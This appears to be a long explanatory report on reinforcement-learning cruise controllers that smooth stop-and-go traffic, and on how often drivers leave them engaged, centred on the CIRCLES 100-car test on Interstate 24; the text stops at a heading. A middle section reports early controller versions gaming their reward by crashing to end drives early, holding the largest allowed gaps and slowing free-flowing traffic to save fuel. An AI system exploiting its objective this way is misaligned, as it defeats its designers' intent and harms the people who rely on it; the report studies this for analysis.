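# Why drivers and traffic operators override learned traffic controllers, and how often they leave them on

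## Stop-and-go traffic, learned cruise control and the people who can switch it off

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road, often with no visible cause such as a crash or a closed lane. Drivers repeatedly slow to a crawl and speed up again, which wastes fuel and adds to emissions. A car that keeps a steadier speed than its neighbours can damp these waves. Several research groups have built cruise controllers that do this automatically, some using reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

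These controllers work in mixed autonomy, meaning traffic in which some vehicles are under automated control and people drive the rest. The controlled car also has a person at the wheel, who can end the automation at any moment with a pedal, the steering wheel or a button. This is called a takeover. A controller can smooth traffic only while it is on, so its benefit on a real road depends on how long drivers leave it on as well as on how well it drives.

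### How a wave grows, and how one car can absorb it

Suppose a driver in a busy lane brakes lightly because another car has moved in ahead. The driver behind reacts a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to brake a little harder to restore it. The third driver brakes harder still, and a dozen cars back somebody stops. This creates a band of slow traffic. Cars leave the front of the band while others join the back, so it moves backwards along the road even though the cars are heading forwards. In light traffic the gaps are long enough for the disturbance to die out, but above a critical density it grows.

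No bottleneck or mistake is necessary. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, simulated 22 cars on a ring road with a driver model that has only two parts. Each driver moves towards the speed that suits the current gap, and also towards the speed of the car ahead. In its simplest form the model gives the acceleration as

a × (V(h) − v) + b × (v_lead − v) / h

where h is the gap, v is the driver's own speed, V(h) is the speed the driver would like at that gap, v_lead is the speed of the car ahead, and a and b are fixed weights. Waves appear in the simulation and persist.

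A car can absorb a wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead instead of matching its changes in speed. Suppose the car in front alternates between 20 seconds at 10 metres per second and 20 seconds at 4. A follower who holds a constant 7 falls 60 metres further behind during the fast spell and makes them up during the slow one. Both cars cover 280 metres in 40 seconds, but the driver behind the follower now has a car ahead that never brakes, so the wave doesn't travel further back.

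Smoothing requires the extra 60 metres of gap, and longer waves need more. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) estimate that smoothing can require a gap of up to 0.2 miles (about 320 metres), which they consider often impractical on a real freeway. To test a smaller gap, they reconstructed car journeys from nine weeks of weekday peak traffic on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. For each journey, they computed a smoother version with the same endpoints and travel time that never fell more than 0.1 miles behind the original. Carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars were 9.8% to 14.1% lower in the smoother versions, depending on the lane. These figures are a benchmark, calculated separately for each journey without a controller or any reaction from surrounding drivers.

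### The ring-road experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known physical demonstration, described in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They put 21 cars (22 in the last run) on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around, copying an earlier Japanese experiment in which waves had formed with no outside trigger. University of Arizona employees drove all but one of the cars. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush hour and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves. A trained driver steered the remaining car, which could switch between manual and automatic speed control. A camera at the centre of the ring tracked every car, and a logger in each recorded its fuel use.

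Stop-and-go waves formed in all three runs, and the team let them persist for at least 45 seconds before intervening. In run A, the car used FollowerStopper, a fixed rule that holds a chosen speed unless safety requires a lower one. In run B, a trained driver without automation tried to hold a speed relayed by an observer, first 14 and then 16 miles per hour. In run C, a controller calculated a target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds.

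| Run | Control of the one car | Speed variation (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 (−81%) | 24.6 → 14.1 (−43%) | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14% |
| B | Trained human driver | 2.36 → 1.19 (−50%) | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22%) | 9.50 → 2.27 | +10% |
| C | Controller using its own average speed | 3.85 → 1.74 (−55%) | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28%) | 9.66 → 2.47 | −2.5% |

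The figures cover all the cars on the track and compare the first spell of waves with the best spell under control. This overstates the improvement, particularly in run A, where the result depended closely on the chosen speed. At 7.5 metres per second the car matched the average speed of the traffic and the wave almost disappeared, but at 8.0 it was trying to go faster than the traffic and a wave came back. Waves also returned in runs A and B when the driver of the special car went back to ordinary driving. In run B, this raised fuel use across all the cars to 21.6 litres per 100 kilometres, almost exactly where it had started.

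Traffic is easy to smooth on a ring because nobody can change lanes into the gap ahead of the controlled car, and that one car influences the other 20. Ji and colleagues point out that speeds in the ring experiments stayed below 30 miles per hour and that the waves, at about seven per mile, were roughly ten times as dense as on real freeways. There is also some evidence from an open road. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes of Interstate 24 reduced speed oscillations in the traffic around it.

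### From adaptive cruise control to a learned policy

Many cars already have part of the necessary equipment in adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed, or a set time gap to the car ahead, while the driver steers. Stern and colleagues argued that such systems could in principle do what their car did, given some outside information about the traffic. A car that keeps a fixed time gap has to repeat most of the speed changes of the car ahead, whereas a smoothing controller lets the gap vary so that the speed can stay steady.

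The ring-road controllers were formulas that engineers wrote by hand. In RL the engineers specify a goal and let a training program search for the rule. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical case with four ingredients:

- The observation is the information the controller receives: its own speed, the speed and distance of the car in front, and estimates of traffic speed further down the road.
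- The action is its output, an acceleration between −3 and +1.5 metres per second squared.
- The reward is a score for each moment of driving. It falls as the controlled car and the 24 simulated cars behind it burn more fuel, and there are further penalties for harsh acceleration and for gaps that are too small or too large.
- The policy is the trained rule that turns observations into actions, in this case a small neural network.

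In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe the learned controllers that later went into a 100-car test on Interstate 24. The controllers are trained on many short simulated drives behind a car that repeats a journey recorded on that highway. After each batch of drives, the program adjusts the neural network to make high-scoring actions more likely.

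In simulation, Lichtlé and colleagues obtained fuel savings of over 15% on journeys with many stop-and-go waves at a penetration rate of 4%, meaning that 4% of vehicles carried the controller. The controlled cars smoothed out most of the waves at a 10% penetration rate, but fewer at 4%, and fewer still when simulated drivers could change lanes.

Penetration rate counts the cars that have a controller, whether or not it is on. The distinction hardly matters in these simulations, because the controlled cars have no occupants who might object. But on a road, if 4% of cars have the controller and their drivers use it half the time, on average only 2% of cars are smoothing traffic. Most simulation research has focused on other questions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers use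 AI to model human and automated driving, but explicitly excludes methods that model the handover of control between the two.

### Who can intervene, and who benefits

Either the driver of an equipped car or an operator in a traffic control centre can override a learned traffic controller. Operators supervise the speed limits on overhead signs, the signals on entrance ramps and the traffic lights in a city. Learned policies have begun to set some of those too, as in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024). There is an incentive problem because the operator's job is to keep a whole road moving, while the driver wants to get home.

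A smoothing car holds back when the car ahead pulls away, so its driver sees a long stretch of empty road. Much of the benefit goes to the cars behind. The reward that Lichtlé and colleagues used reflects this by averaging fuel use over 25 vehicles, only one of which is the driver's own. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an earlier RL study, describes its control objective as having altruism built in. Lane choice involves a similar conflict. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models traffic weaving between lanes at a highway ramp and finds that drivers who each minimise their own delay consistently fail to reach the arrangement that would minimise everybody's.

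A driver who leaves the controller on may lose very little time, since a car that holds the average speed arrives when it would have anyway, and it also uses less fuel. But other drivers respond to the gap it leaves ahead. Ji and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments, cars cut into the gap and impatient drivers tailgated. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which proposes a rival controller, criticises the automatic controllers from the ring road as prone to leave long gaps that invite cut-ins. Stern and colleagues had already pointed out that in run A the large gap disappeared once the wave had gone, but a driver still has to deal with the gap until then.

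Cut-ins can also help traffic as a whole while making the driver who loses a place want to press the accelerator. In simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, the large gaps reduced throughput, and throughput was best when neighbouring cars were free to fill them. The evidence for the driver's reaction is indirect, since these studies modelled or measured traffic and did not examine drivers' choices.

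### Trust, reliance and engagement

Trust is a driver's attitude towards a controller, and reliance is the behaviour of leaving it in control. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the review that established this usage, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator can trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

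Lee and See also use two older terms for the ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation in situations it can't handle, as when the pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to intervene while the autopilot crashed the plane. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have worked, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Switching off a smoothing controller looks like disuse, but the term fits poorly if the driver has correctly judged that the controller serves other people's goals, because trust in this sense concerns the driver's own goals.

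The usual measure of drivers' reliance on a controller on the road is the engagement rate, which is the time or distance the controller is active as a share of the time or distance it is available. If a commute takes 60 minutes and the driver uses the controller for 30 of the 40 minutes it is available, the engagement rate is 75%, although the controller was active for only half of the trip. The rate also doesn't show whether the driver or the system ended the control. Some interruptions are dropouts, in which the system disengages by itself, for instance below a minimum speed, and these are not evidence of how much the driver trusts it.

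Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which people base their trust:

- Performance is what the automation does. A driver whose car has slowed early and gently for every queue this week has grounds of this kind.
- Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. A driver may understand that the car is hanging back because traffic half a mile ahead has slowed.
- Purpose is why somebody built it. A driver who knows that the controller exists to smooth traffic for the whole road can make sense of a gap that would otherwise look like a fault.

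Research into relationships between people suggests that trust is less fragile when it includes an understanding of motives than when it rests on reliable performance alone. Understanding the purpose of a smoothing controller could strengthen or weaken a driver's trust, since the driver who understands it best also knows who benefits.

A second framework sorts trust by its source. Hoff and Bashir derived it from 127 experiments with human participants, in a 2015 review also called *Trust in automation*. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which *Trust in automated vehicles* links to age, gender, culture and personality. Some people will turn off cruise control in any car they drive. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, so the same driver may leave the controller on along a dry, open road and take over in heavy rain or when a truck starts to merge.

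Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into the trust a person has before first using the system and the trust that forms during use. The first kind can change without any driving. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites an experiment in which participants' learned trust rose after they read a description of what the system could and could not do. That experiment used ordinary ACC, not a wave-smoothing controller.

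## What the learned controller optimises and how that feels to a driver

Drivers judge a smoothing controller by what it does to their own car, which depends on what its designers rewarded during training. The most fully documented learned example comes from CIRCLES, a research consortium that university engineers formed in 2019. CIRCLES built the controller for its November 2022 test with 100 cars on Interstate 24. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97 of the cars ran it.

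The controller changes the set speed and following gap of the car's own ACC, much as a driver would with the buttons on the steering wheel. The team's four earlier versions set the acceleration directly, and the early failures show how closely a policy's driving follows what it is rewarded for.

### A simulator that replays real drives

Simulating a whole highway with thousands of cars is slow and needs careful calibration, so the team built a simpler simulator from recordings. An instrumented car had repeatedly driven 14.5 kilometres of Interstate 24 near Nashville, logging its speed, position and gap to the car ahead. The training data came mainly from 60 westbound trips totalling 8.8 hours. In the single-lane simulator, the controlled car drives behind a replay of one of these trips, with a line of simulated human drivers behind it.

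The human drivers obey the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap ahead, and a sets how quickly the car can accelerate. The driver's desired gap, s*, grows with speed and grows further when the car is closing on the one in front. A driver with plenty of room speeds up until v is close to v₀, but brakes if the gap shrinks below s*. The team chose constants that make the line of cars unstable in slow traffic, so small slowdowns in the recording grow into waves.

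For some tests, Jang and colleagues added a lane-changing model in which other cars cut in with a probability that depends on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead. The policy controls its car throughout, with or without cut-ins. They never state this as an assumption, but their simulated gains therefore apply to an engagement rate of 100%.

### What the early rewards paid for

Version 1 of the policy received only the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Its reward consisted entirely of penalties:

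reward = −c₀ × fuel − c₁ × acceleration²

The c's are fixed weights. Squared acceleration is a proxy for discomfort and also correlates with wasted fuel. Cars trained on this reward crashed, because every moment of driving lost points and a policy could improve its score by ending the drive early. The policies also opened large gaps, because these scored better under the fuel model.

Version 2 gave one point for every moment of driving and took points away when the gap left a permitted range. The crashes and the large gaps continued, and most of the policies made fuel economy worse. Some saved fuel for the controlled car, but not for the traffic as a whole.

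In version 3, the team counted the fuel used by both the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it, and scored the policy over longer stretches of driving. The crashes stopped, and average fuel economy rose by 20% across the simulated traffic and by 27% for the controlled car. But the policy now held the car at the largest gap the rules allowed.

Such a gap would look enormous to a driver. Lichtlé and colleagues describe two safety guards that limit the gap in the acceleration-based design. One makes the car speed up once the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. The other brakes hard if the car is less than six seconds from a collision, calculated as though it were going somewhat faster than it is. When the car and the one ahead are both travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), the guards allow any gap between 30 and 180 metres.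 Jang and colleagues say the upper limit is meant to keep "reasonable, socially-acceptable gaps". An upper limit is necessary because the surest way to save fuel is to stop the car.

Version 4 added a small penalty that grows with the gap and a new input, a target speed based on traffic further down the road. The controlled cars then kept gaps that the team considered reasonable, and fuel economy across all traffic improved by 23%. Because both changes were made at once, this result doesn't show how much the gap penalty alone reduced the fuel savings. Lichtlé and colleagues found with a similar controller that savings grew with the maximum gap they allowed.

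The driver does save fuel in return for the long gap. In version 4, as in version 3, the controlled car's fuel economy rose by 27%, more than the average increase for the traffic around it.

### The Speed Planner and its late data

The target speed comes from the Speed Planner, a program on a central server. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a "Lagrangian variable speed limit", meaning one that travels with individual cars instead of applying at a fixed point on the road.

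Much of the planner's information comes from INRIX, which provides live traffic data. INRIX divides the highway into segments about half a mile long and gives one average speed across all lanes for each. The figures refresh every minute, but they are about three minutes old when they arrive. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that found delays of three to five minutes, and in some cases up to ten.

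A delay of a few minutes in the INRIX data matters in stop-and-go traffic. In three minutes, a car doing 40 miles per hour covers two miles, and a wave travelling backwards at 10 miles per hour moves half a mile, the length of a segment. To compensate, the planner predicts current speeds from past data, then corrects the prediction with reports from the test cars, which send their speed and position to the server every second. The planner uses these reports over the INRIX figures because they arrive almost immediately and apply to a single lane.

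Next, the planner averages the estimated speeds over the road ahead:

target speed at x = (1 / w) × ∫ v(s) ds, for s from x to x + w

where x is the car's position, v(s) is the estimated traffic speed at point s, and w is the length of road included in the average. Suppose w is one mile, and traffic is moving at 50 miles per hour for the next half mile and at 10 for the half mile after that. The target is 30. A car that followed it exactly would slow down while all the traffic its driver could see was still doing 50. If the planner detects a standing bottleneck, it also sets a zone of slower driving upstream, using a separate RL policy.

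Each car fetches the latest target from the server and combines it with readings from its own sensors, as Hayat and colleagues describe. It's not clear how much the downstream information helps. When Lichtlé and colleagues withheld it from their acceleration-based policy at a 4% penetration rate, the gain in fuel economy on a drive with many waves fell only from 20% to 17%. But that policy also received the speed and distance of the car ahead, which the policy used on the road did not receive.

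### Cruise-control buttons instead of pedals

The team switched to ACC in version 5 largely for practical reasons. It could send acceleration commands to only a few of the available cars, while control through ACC allowed a fleet of nearly 100 and kept the manufacturers' own safety functions working. The policy became less precise because the ACC decides how to carry out each request, but Jang and colleagues judged the ride smoother.

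Behind another car, ACC keeps the chosen time gap but never exceeds the set speed. The learned policy has an output for each setting:

- The speed setting is the highest speed at which the ACC may drive.
- The gap setting is one, two or three bars, which correspond to roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. At 40 miles per hour these are gaps of about 21, 27 and 36 metres.

A three-bar gap is still short for absorbing a traffic wave. The policy can open a longer one by keeping the set speed low. If the car ahead accelerates to 55 miles per hour while the set speed stays at 40, the gap grows by 67 metres in ten seconds, regardless of the gap setting.

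To support as many types of car as possible, the team replaced the distance to the car in front in the policy's inputs with a yes-or-no signal for whether the ACC has detected a car within about 80 metres. The team called this the "minicar" flag, after the small car icon on the dashboard. The policy also receives the car's speed, the current ACC settings, the planner's target speed and a short record of recent accelerations. Below 60 miles per hour, it also receives target speeds for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 kilometre ahead, the car's recent speeds and the policy's own recent requests.

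The reward for the deployed version is

reward = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃F − c₄G

- The 1 is a fixed payment for each moment of driving, which makes it worthwhile to keep going.
- The term c₁a² penalises acceleration and braking. Squaring means that braking twice as hard costs four times as much.
- The term c₂(v − v_target)² penalises any difference between the car's speed and the planner's target. A car 10 miles per hour away from the target loses four times as many points as a car 5 away.
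- F is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the human-driven cars behind it.
- G is 1 when the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The simulator can apply this penalty during training even though the policy never receives the exact gap.

Only the acceleration term is aimed directly at comfort, although the gap limits also rule out some driving that people would find strange. The reward has no term for the chance that a driver will take over. It includes journey time only indirectly, through the target speed, and this caused trouble in light traffic.

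### Simulated gains, and the problem of the open road

Before the road test, Lee and colleagues compared 12 candidate controllers, each with two variants of the Speed Planner, in three simulated situations. At a bottleneck, where the permitted speed fell as traffic became denser, they mainly wanted higher throughput. In stop-and-go waves, they wanted lower fuel use with no loss of throughput or speed. Free-flowing traffic had no waves to smooth, so the controller only had to avoid making anything worse.

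The table gives results from Jang and colleagues for one variant of the planner at a 4% penetration rate. It compares each policy with traffic that has only simulated human drivers. The combined controller, the one used on the road, follows the low-speed policy below 60 miles per hour and the high-speed policy above it.

| Situation | Policy | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
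| Bottleneck | Low-speed | −6.7% | +14.7% | +8.7% |
| Bottleneck | High-speed | −0.9% | +13.2% | +3.2% |
| Bottleneck | Combined | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Stop-and-go waves | Low-speed | −18.5% | +2.0% | −1.7% |
| Stop-and-go waves | High-speed | +1.4% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Stop-and-go waves | Combined | −17.5% | +1.7% | −2.1% |
| Free flow | Low-speed | −25.1% | +2.4% | −27.5% |
| Free flow | High-speed | 0.0% | +1.6% | +0.3% |
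| Free flow | Combined | 0.0% | +1.6% | +0.3% |

The fuel figures that Jang and colleagues describe as gains in fuel economy are actually reductions in fuel used per mile. In free flow, for example, the low-speed policy raised fuel economy from 36.85 to 49.22 miles per gallon, which is 25% less fuel per mile, or 34% more miles per gallon.

In free flow, that policy saved fuel by slowing traffic from an average of 72 miles per hour to 52, so a seven-mile trip took eight minutes instead of six. It still looks excellent if judged only on fuel and throughput. With the other planner variant, the average fell to 47. A car uses less fuel per mile at 52 than at 72, mainly because air resistance is lower, and in a single-lane simulator the cars behind must slow down too. The penalty for missing the target speed should have discouraged this, but it was probably too weak to outweigh the fuel saved.

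On a real highway, the driver of such a car would have an empty road ahead but be travelling 20 miles per hour slower than traffic in the next lane. Few drivers would probably leave the controller on. The policy also failed to meet the designers' own criteria, which said that free-flow speed should not get worse.

The high-speed policy does not help with waves, but it keeps up with free-flowing traffic, so the team switched to it above 60 miles per hour. In the free-flow runs, the combined controller's results are identical to those of the high-speed policy, which suggests that the low-speed policy was never active. At the bottleneck, the change reduced the fuel saving from 6.7% to 2.9%, although throughput held up. The combined controller is also awkward for drivers coming out of a wave, because the car is still below 60 and the low-speed policy stays active just as the traffic ahead pulls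 away.

The gain depends heavily on which drive is replayed. With the other planner variant, the combined controller cut fuel use by 23% in the stop-and-go test. In a separate simulation of congested traffic on Interstate 24, where controlled vehicles also made up 4% of traffic, Jang and colleagues measured only a 9.1% improvement in miles per gallon.

Lane changes also affect fuel savings. Lichtlé and colleagues tested their acceleration-based controller on six recorded drives at the same penetration rate. Depending on the drive, fuel economy improved by 4% to 20% without lane changes and by 6% to 15% when other cars could cut in and out. The largest gain shrank by about a quarter, while the gain on a mostly free-flowing drive increased.

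### A limit on sudden changes

After feedback from drivers, the team put a limit on the speed setting. The onboard software takes the car's average speed over the last second and keeps the new setting between 15 miles per hour below that average and 5 above it. It then applies a fixed range of 20 to 73 miles per hour:

1. lower bound = recent average − 15, and upper bound = recent average + 5
2. if the policy's request is outside these bounds, move it to the nearer one
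3. if the result is below 20 or above 73, move it to 20 or 73

At an average speed of 40 miles per hour, the bounds are 25 and 45. A request for 20 becomes 25, a request for 60 becomes 45, and a request for 35 goes through unchanged. At an average of 70, the upper bound would be 75, but the fixed ceiling lowers it to 73, which is still above the posted limit of 70. In a queue moving at 5 miles per hour, the setting is always 20, but the car doesn't surge forward because the ACC still maintains a gap to the car in front.

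Jang and colleagues describe the purpose as smooth, comfortable control. Lee and colleagues add safety and social acceptability, particularly because the policy has so little information about the car ahead. On the first day of the test week, when five cars were testing the learned controller on the road, the speed setting defaulted to 59 miles per hour when a car was at a full stop. The team added new limiting logic for the next day.

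The limit prevents sudden jumps in the set speed, but it doesn't stop the car from driving slowly. The bounds move with the car's speed, so if the policy keeps requesting 20 miles per hour, the set speed will be 25 at first and then 20 once the car's average speed has fallen to 35. After a wave, the set speed can be only 5 miles per hour above the car's current speed, so the car probably accelerates gently even when the traffic ahead has already pulled away. Passengers may find this comfortable, but it leaves a gap that an impatient driver will want to close.

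### On the dashboard and out of sight

The driver turns on the ACC with a button on the steering wheel. From then on, a small computer in the car can change the settings by imitating presses of the other buttons. One press of plus or minus changes the set speed by 1 mile per hour, and holding the button changes it in steps of 5. Another button cycles through the three gap settings. The dashboard shows the set speed as a green number and the gap as green bars between two vehicles, and both can change without the driver touching anything. In a photograph that Jang and colleagues took during a drive, the display shows 45 miles per hour and three bars.

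The driver and the policy have quite different information about the same stretch of road:

| Information | Learned policy below 60 mph | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own speed | Yes | Yes |
| Set speed and gap bars | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a car is within about 80 metres | Yes | Yes |
| Distance to the car ahead | No; only the ACC uses it | Yes, by eye |
| Brake lights and merging vehicles | No | Yes |
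| Target speeds for the next kilometre | Yes | No |

An ordinary ACC display does not show the planner's target speed or the age of the data behind it. Suppose traffic is moving at 50 miles per hour and the set speed drops to 35. The planner may have found a queue half a mile ahead. If so, the driver will reach it in less than a minute and may understand why the car slowed. But the queue may have cleared while the data were in transit, in which case the road stays open and the driver never learns the reason. A takeover would undo useful smoothing in the first case and be sensible in the second, but the driver cannot tell which case it is when the set speed changes.

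## The 100-car test on Interstate 24 and what it recorded about engagement

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES team ran its controllers in 100 cars with hired drivers during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24. The MegaVanderTest, as the team called it, was the largest experiment of its kind at the time. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports a total of 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours of driving.

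The researchers set out to measure traffic, so most of what they published about engagement is a few counts and percentages in papers on other topics. They reported that the controllers were active 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. How to interpret these figures depends on who was driving, what the team had told the drivers to do, and what else could stop a controller from running.

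*Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes three years of preparation, including two small trials in 2021. In one, four cars ran cruise controllers learned from recorded drives. In the other, ten cars drove the future test site to collect data for a traffic simulator. Trials this small can show whether the equipment works, but they have too few drivers to show how people in general would respond to it.

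### The drivers and their instructions

The team hired more than 150 drivers so that some could rest while the cars stayed on the road. Lee and colleagues report that the drivers included people from local colleges, security guards, delivery drivers and relatives of team members. The group was mixed, but it was not a random sample of commuters.

Each driver learned one route and finished training with a practice lap. The instructions came in order of priority, with the acronym SNAP:

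- Safety: nobody should get hurt.
- Navigation: stay on the assigned route.
- ACC: switch on the cruise control when it is safe to do so, in the westbound direction.
- Position: stay in the assigned lane.

A driver who switched off the controller to avoid a hazard or to reach an exit was therefore doing what the team had asked.

On test mornings the drivers arrived at 5:30 for a licence check and a safety briefing. The first cars left at 6:00, and the team wanted most of them on the highway by 7:30. Before each departure, a crew member talked the driver through engaging the cruise control. One of two professors then repeated the main instructions and asked whether the driver felt comfortable. Drivers could stay out for two hours or come back sooner for a break. Afterwards they took whichever car was free on the same route, which could put them in a different lane.

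These arrangements probably raised engagement above what private owners would choose. Using the controller was part of the drivers' job, and someone had explained it to them again a few minutes earlier. They were paid to drive loops and had no destination to reach, so they lost nothing when the car hung back, while a commuter might be late for work. The drivers' lack of practice with the system and the software changes during the week may have lowered engagement.

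### Two loops towards Nashville

All 100 cars were originally going to drive one loop, west from exit 66 to exit 57 and back. Ameli and colleagues calculated that a loop would take about 34 minutes, so the fleet would send 176 extra cars an hour through each set of traffic lights. At one of them, only 355 vehicles an hour normally made the left turn that the fleet would make. The team expected a long queue there, so it split the fleet between two overlapping routes. The orange route ran between exits 64 and 57, and the yellow route between exits 66 and 60.

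On both routes, drivers used the controller on a congested westbound leg towards Nashville, then returned to the start on an eastbound leg. Every loop therefore included a long stretch where the team didn't want the controller on.

The cars stayed out of the far-left carpool lane, and a label inside each car assigned the driver to one of the other three lanes. Lee and colleagues found in the data that drivers largely kept to their assigned lanes. This probably removed some ordinary reasons for a takeover, since changing lanes often requires drivers to speed up or slow down by hand. It also meant that a driver who disliked the gap ahead could not simply move over.

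Ninety-seven of the cars were Nissan Rogues, in which the software worked through the car's own adaptive cruise control. The other three came from Toyota and Cadillac. One of them, a Toyota RAV4, ran a controller that engineers had written by hand and that had quite different access to the car.

### Five mornings of changing software

Conditions differed from day to day. Jang and colleagues describe the early trouble with the speed setting, and Lee and colleagues report the engagement rates.

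| Day | Conditions | Time with control active |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | Five cars tried the learned controller; the set speed defaulted to 59 mph at a full stop | – |
| Tuesday 15 | New limits on the set speed | – |
| Wednesday 16 | Less reliable delivery of traffic information; one RAV4 ran the hand-written controller | 38% |
| Thursday 17 | More reliable delivery of traffic information | 78% |
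| Friday 18 | About 160 inbound runs an hour between 7 and 9 a.m. | – |

When a driver returned to the parking lot and turned the car off, the car uploaded its data over the lot's wireless network. The team could study the data that day and have the cars install new software the next time they started. Nice and colleagues count tens of software versions, of which 19 ran on at least ten cars and six on at least 50. The updates helped the engineers fix problems quickly, but they make the days hard to compare, because drivers on Thursday may not have been using the same controller as on Wednesday.

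The equipment was reliable. A monitoring page showed each car in green once its computer, power supply and connections were working, and staff waited for green before sending it out. Ameli and colleagues report that every vehicle operated in all four of the experiments they count. But a car can pass these checks and still receive its target speeds late on the highway, so the hardware record does not rule out the communication problems that Lee and colleagues describe for Wednesday.

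### What switched the controller on and off

Drivers turned on the experimental controller the same way as ordinary cruise control, once they had safely reached their assigned lane. But they did not fully control whether it then ran. Away from the highway, the software fell back to the manufacturer's ACC. The team also used a whitelist on the central server to control which cars could run the experimental software.

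A car could be in one of three states: manual driving, the manufacturer's ACC, or ACC under experimental control. The two kinds of ACC would have looked much alike to the driver until the set speed changed without a button press. If the server blocked a car, its driver could turn on the ACC, leave it alone for the whole run, and still be counted as not using the experimental controller.

Drivers most predictably switched off the experimental controller as they prepared to leave the highway. Maps published by Nice and colleagues show each inbound run as a line, coloured where the controller was active and grey where it was not. For cars that turned around near mile marker 3.5, the lines consistently end in grey for this reason. A driver who switches off half a mile before the end of a five-mile run can't use the controller for more than 90% of the distance, even if they like the system.

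The table separates this from other reasons control could be inactive on a westbound run, and lists the evidence each reason should leave in the cars' records. These records include signals from each car's internal network, its position, and dashboard camera video.

| Why control is off | Evidence it should leave | Does it suggest dislike? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is still merging | Position near an entrance | No |
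| The driver is about to exit | Position near the exit | No |
| The server blocks control | Server records | No |
| The ACC drops out | ACC ends with no pedal or button input | No |
| The driver brakes for a car that cuts in | Brake input; the other car on video | Not by itself |
| The driver finds the speed or gap unpleasant | Button or pedal input with nothing unusual ahead | Probably |

Even the last row takes some guesswork to interpret. A driver might press the accelerator because the gap felt embarrassing, because a driver behind was flashing their headlights, or because the car didn't seem to be responding when traffic started moving again. These reasons call for different changes to the controller, and the only way to tell them apart is to ask the driver.

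### Why 58 out of 86 is not an engagement rate

Nice and colleagues report three maximum counts, apparently for Friday: 99 cars running the team's software at the same time, 86 on the test stretch, and 58 travelling inbound with control active. Dividing the last count by either of the others does not give an engagement rate, whether the denominator is the 86 cars on the stretch (67%) or all 99 (59%).

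The main problem is that the 58 cars were all inbound, while the 86 include cars driving back east, whose drivers were not supposed to use the controller. The 99 also include cars in the parking lot or at a turnaround, because a car counted as running as soon as it started recording data.

The counts also cover different lengths of time. Nice and colleagues describe the 58 cars as simultaneously active, but they counted inbound cars with control engaged within five-minute windows, so a car could count even if its driver used the controller for only part of a window. Inbound test cars also kept arriving, one every 22 seconds on average, so about 14 entered the stretch in five minutes.

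The published counts are consistent with engagement rates of both 80% and 63%, depending on how many cars are inbound. Suppose 86 cars are on the stretch, 55 of them inbound, and 44 of the inbound cars have control active, so the engagement rate at that moment is 80%. Over the next five minutes, 14 more cars enter and their drivers turn on the controller. The window now contains 58 cars that have used it, or 67% of 86. If congestion is heavier and 70 of the 86 cars are inbound, the same 44 active cars give a rate of only 63%.

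Finally, the maximum counts may not have occurred at the same time. For example, the number of cars on the stretch could have peaked at 7:30 and the number of active controllers at 8:15, after some drivers had gone for a break. The maximums also don't show how many cars or active controllers were on the stretch during the rest of the morning.

The penetration rate also doesn't measure engagement, because it includes test cars with control switched off. Nice and colleagues compared the number of test cars with the total flow of 6,000 to 8,000 vehicles an hour. They estimate that test cars made up 2.0% to 2.7% of inbound traffic across all four lanes on Friday, or 2.7% to 3.6% in the three lanes the test cars used.

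### From 38% to 78% in a day

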